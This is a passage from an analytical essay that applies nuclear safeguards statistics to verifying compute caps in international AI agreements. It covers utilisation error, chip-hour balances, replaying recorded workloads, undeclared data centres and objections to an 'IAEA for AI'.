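| 5% (assumed) | 1.12 | 1.26 | almost 100% |
| 15% (assumed) | 1.30 | 1.68 | 84% |
| 29% (chip-hours known, utilisation unknown) | 1.62 | 2.6 | 41% |
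| Typical gap of a factor of 1.4 (measured) | 1.74 | 3.0 | 34% |

The last row uses the average gap that Erben and colleagues found between developers' own two estimates as one standard deviation of *d*. This gap is weak evidence of how well an outside party could measure compute.

### Many runs and one utilisation figure

A regulator who checks many runs, or one run spread over many sites, can average the values of *d*. How much this helps depends on how much of the error the runs share. Suppose that 12 of the regulator's 15 percent come from a utilisation figure that it applies to every run, and that the other 9 vary from run to run (12² + 9² = 15²). Let the developer's 5 percent consist of a shared error of 3 percent and a varying one of 4. If the developer understates every run by the same factor, the smallest factor that the regulator detects with 95 percent probability is:

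| Runs checked | If all errors were independent | With the shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 1.30 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 1.14 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 1.05 | 1.50 |

An error in the shared utilisation figure biases every compute total calculated from it, just as a scale that reads high overstates the weight of every drum. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report each customer's total compute to the US Bureau of Industry and Security or to accredited auditors twice a year. The companies would use the hardware formula, so any percentage error in the utilisation figure would cause an equal percentage error in the total.

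Suppose the regulator assumes 50 percent utilisation but an honest developer achieves 40 percent. Every estimate is then 25 percent too high. The chance of a false alarm is 36 percent with one run. It rises to 66 percent with 16 runs because averaging lowers the alarm threshold to a ratio of 1.23, while the bias stays at 1.25.

Utilisation is hard to estimate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of less than 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. It also distinguishes the operations a model needs from those the chips perform. Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from six to eight operations per parameter and token. If a developer counts six and a regulator measures eight,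 their totals differ by a factor of 1.33, which alone exceeds the 1.30 threshold for a single run.

### A balance of chip-hours

The D test covers only the runs that a developer declares. To look for an undeclared one, a regulator needs something like MUF, and chip-hours suit this better than operations. Operations obey no law like the conservation of mass, but every chip has exactly 24 hours in a day, whatever its owner does with them:

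unaccounted chip-hours = available − training − inference − idle

Inference means running a finished model for users, and idle time includes repairs. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that such "compute accounting" aims to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The table lists amounts in millions of chip-hours. In every row, the developer uses 7 million chip-hours for the same training run and changes only the records.

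| What the developer declares | Training | Inference | Idle | Unaccounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 43 | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| Everything except the run | 36 | 20 | 9 | 7 |
| The run as 5 of inference and 2 of idle time | 36 | 25 | 11 | 0 |

If the whole balance has an uncertainty of 3 percent, its standard deviation is 2.16 million chip-hours and its detection limit is 7.1 million. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, about 40 percent of an H100's peak, the limit equals 10²⁵ FLOP. The balance would just detect the run in the second row, and a developer could train a model at the EU threshold within the uncertainty. Detecting a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would require an uncertainty of about 0.3 percent. The limit grows with throughput, as it does at a reprocessing plant.

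The 3 percent is an assumption. Baker and colleagues cite a measurement of one contribution to it. When Meta trained Llama 3, it observed that training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day.

Counting the available hours is probably the easy part. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes inspectors who choose chip identifiers at random and ask the operator to produce those chips. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips were missing, a sample of 299 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

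Converting declared work into hours is harder. In one of Baker and colleagues' methods, the regulator verifies the number of operations a developer declares and divides it by the number a chip should perform in an hour, which again depends on utilisation. Suppose the regulator assumes 40 percent but the developer secretly reaches 50. Training that took 34.4 million chip-hours then accounts for 43 million, and the developer can use the other 8.6 million for an undeclared run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP without leaving a gap in the balance. If the regulator assumes 50 percent to prevent this, an honest developer who achieves only 40 has 8.6 million hours to explain. Baker and colleagues prefer the high assumption and suggest that the regulator help developers reach it, with compensation if necessary. Under either assumption, an error in the utilisation figure can outweigh the 3 percent.

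The third row of the table shows the falsification that MUF cannot detect. The balance closes, so the regulator can find the missing hours only by re-measuring the declared inference and idle time. If it re-measured both without error, *D* would be −7 million and the corrected balance 7 million, as in the nuclear examples.

A power meter on each server can test the idle hours, since a chip at full power is not idle. Telling training from inference requires more kinds of data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that classifiers using power, network and chip data have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, though less reliably when a developer spreads a run over several providers. If 5 percent of the chip-hours in this example were misclassified, the error would be 3.6 million chip-hours, about equal to the alarm threshold for the balance. The classifier tests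 also did not involve a developer trying to disguise the work.

### Re-running recorded work

An inspector can weigh a drum again next year but can't measure a chip-hour after it has passed, so someone must record at the time whatever the regulator will want to check later. Unlike a drum, though, a computation can be repeated, and a second run on the same inputs can produce exactly the same output.

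How closely a repeated run matches the original depends on the hardware and software. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that small rounding differences between two runs can accumulate during training until an honest repetition ends with different parameters. For inference on Nvidia chips, Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, traced most of the apparent randomness to unrecorded settings. Repeated runs agreed in every bit once the chip type, the model, the software versions, the division of work between chips and the number of requests processed together were fixed, except in a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduced the chips' results on an ordinary processor, so a regulator would not always need the same hardware.

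Cankaya did not test training, where such routines are more common. *ReplayAudit* (2026) tested fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. It replayed 2,100 steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched bit for bit. The arithmetic that allowed this made each step take 9 to 13 percent longer. Even the largest of these models is only about a thirtieth of the size of Llama 3.1 405B. But exact repetition seems feasible at larger scale, since Baker and colleagues note that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model on fully deterministic infrastructure.

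A regulator would replay short stretches of a run, and not only because this costs less. According to *SciCheck* (2026), two runs of the same procedure from different random starting points reach different and equally valid parameters, so a whole run has no single correct result. A few steps do have a single correct result when they are replayed from a recorded starting state with a recorded sequence of data.

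An exact match simplifies the statistics of the item test. A replay practically always exposes a false record and never fails an honest one, so only selection is left to chance. If a share *p* of the records is false, the probability that *k* random replays find at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Using this formula, Cankaya calculates that if 0.1 percent of the records contain false reports, 3,200 replays would have a 96 percent chance of detecting them, however many records there are. For a typical workload, the replays would take about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as a day of requests to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

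In the chip-hour example, 5 million of the 25 million chip-hours declared as inference are false. If all records are the same size, 14 replays have a 95 percent chance of exposing this. *D* is no longer needed to detect the falsification, but it can still estimate the amount. From 300 replays, the estimate would be 5 million chip-hours with a standard deviation of about 0.6 million. The balance, with its 3 percent uncertainty, cannot reliably detect a loss below 10 percent of the centre's capacity, whereas 299 replays have a 95 percent chance of finding falsification in 1 percent of the records. For recorded work, detection therefore depends on the sample size and hardly at all on measurement error.

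This holds only while honest outputs match. AI systems that call outside tools can, by design, return a different answer each time. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) has the parties agree beforehand how far two outputs may differ and still count as the same. That tolerance limits what the check can detect, much as instrument error limits the weighing of drums, and taking more samples does not remove this limit.

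A developer can also falsify records in ways that random replays rarely find. Baker and colleagues describe "glue-ing", in which a developer joins pieces of different training runs and presents them as one run. Only the joins are false, and with one join among 10,000 stretches, 300 replays have a 3 percent chance of including it. The regulator would therefore need a test that takes little compute, so that it can check every stretch. A developer who wants to account for spare chip-hours in its records can declare the same job twice, or submit code padded with calculations that the chips never performed. A replay would reproduce the declared output in both cases. The regulator can find duplicate jobs by searching for them, but Baker and colleagues consider padding harder to catch.

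As with an operator's declarations, the records also have to be final before the regulator chooses the sample. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It would compute a hash, a short code that changes if the data change, for everything that passes, and send only the hashes to the regulator. The developer would keep the data and have to produce matching originals on request. The device would not stop an undeclared run, but it would make it hard to get the resulting model out of the building. It is still only a design, and Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration version.

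The chip-log plan mentioned earlier samples chips instead of jobs. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that each chip save a hash of the model parameters in its memory at random times, about once every ten days. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to supply a training record that explains each hash. Shavit calculated that, with 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, finding a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within a month with 90 percent probability would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. At 1,000 inspections per inspector a year, this would require 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021.

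Even with no measurement error, Shavit's plan guarantees detection only for runs that use at least twice the compute limit. A hash saved before a run reaches the limit is not evidence of a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. The run must therefore continue long enough past the limit for incriminating hashes to be saved.

### Undeclared sites

These checks cover only chips the regulator knows about. In safeguards, MUF-D misses material that nobody presents for measurement, and the chip-hour balance similarly misses undeclared data centres.

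*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small such a site could be before outside observers could no longer detect it. The table shows its findings for sites that nobody is deliberately hiding, along with the time each would need to perform 10²⁵ FLOP at the speed assumed above.

| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | How visible the site is | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Hard to conceal even with effort | 3 days |
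| 10,000 | Mostly detectable by its large cooling plant | 1 month |
| 1,000 | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 10 months |
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 8 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automatic classifier of satellite images that found every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 such chips need, but missed all four smaller ones in its sample. They do not think anyone can rule out even 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owner actively conceals the site. Each month, 10,000 hidden chips could do as much computing as the declared centre's whole detection limit.

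The alternative to searching for buildings is to follow the chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart prefer this because few companies make advanced chips and developers can increasingly train one model across many small sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let inspectors spot-check samples of chip sales records. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, frame the argument as a balance. The world's computing power is finite, so the more of it declared uses account for, the less can remain for undeclared ones. They add that secret chip production would undermine this balance.

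The opening inventory for such a balance is currently incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips, or 5 percent of the total, untraced. A million chips could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in a month. Tracking new chips would not find these old ones, though the old ones will matter less as they age.

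Baker and colleagues would also rely on whistleblower programmes and interviews, because a large hidden project needs engineers, suppliers and construction staff, any of whom might talk to an inspector. They consider these the simplest measures to set up, but cannot say how well these would work against a state that picks loyal staff and tells each of them little.

### The case against the nuclear comparison

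Krawec considered what 24 of the IAEA's verification tools would look like for AI. The itemised inventory that a nuclear plant submits, which feeds the material balance, becomes a list of all the hardware in a data centre. Krawec rates the feasibility of this list as low because it needs a central body with the power to demand it. Krawec rates a public database of news, patents and shipping records as highly feasible because independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission. The tools most similar to the D statistic and MUF-D are therefore among the least feasible.

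Many writers reject the idea of an "IAEA for AI". Krawec summarises their reasons as differences in technology, enforceability and the role of states, and answers that individual tools may transfer even if the institution does not. But the sceptics have several good points.

Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that computing power has far more peaceful uses than plutonium. Shavit replies that the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs, and that inspectors learned to tell the difference. But inspectors can measure enrichment in the uranium itself, while the same number of operations can produce a harmless model or a dangerous one.

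There is also no agreement on how much compute is too much. Estimates of the significant quantity of plutonium differ by a factor of about eight, but among the proposed treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the strict caps on a training run range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of 1,000. The detection limit of 10²⁵ FLOP for a 100,000-chip centre is a hundred times finer than the highest cap requires and ten times too coarse for the lowest. Whereas the physics of a plutonium bomb is fixed, a compute cap would have to fall as training methods improve. A test that is precise enough today could therefore become inadequate even if its error stayed the same.

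There is some historical support for the sceptics as well. Harack and colleagues write that, on a pessimistic reading, states have never accepted significant limits on a strategically important military technology that had no substitute. Armed forces that depend on AI chips may refuse to reveal where the chips are, and then the regulator cannot count them. The Oxford report nevertheless concludes that rules for computation in data centres, which nobody can verify today, could become verifiable after five years of serious effort.

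Most of these objections concern what states would agree to and don't affect the arithmetic of the tests. Copying, however, can make a detection less useful. Missing plutonium remains a fixed quantity that inspectors can look for, but Shavit notes that the owner of a forbidden model can copy it without detection and run it on consumer hardware. An alarm after the end of a training run may therefore come too late. Shavit proposes setting the test at a fraction of the real limit and inspecting chips continuously, so that the regulator finds the run while it is still under way. Under Shavit's formula, testing at a tenth of the limit requires about ten times as many inspections.
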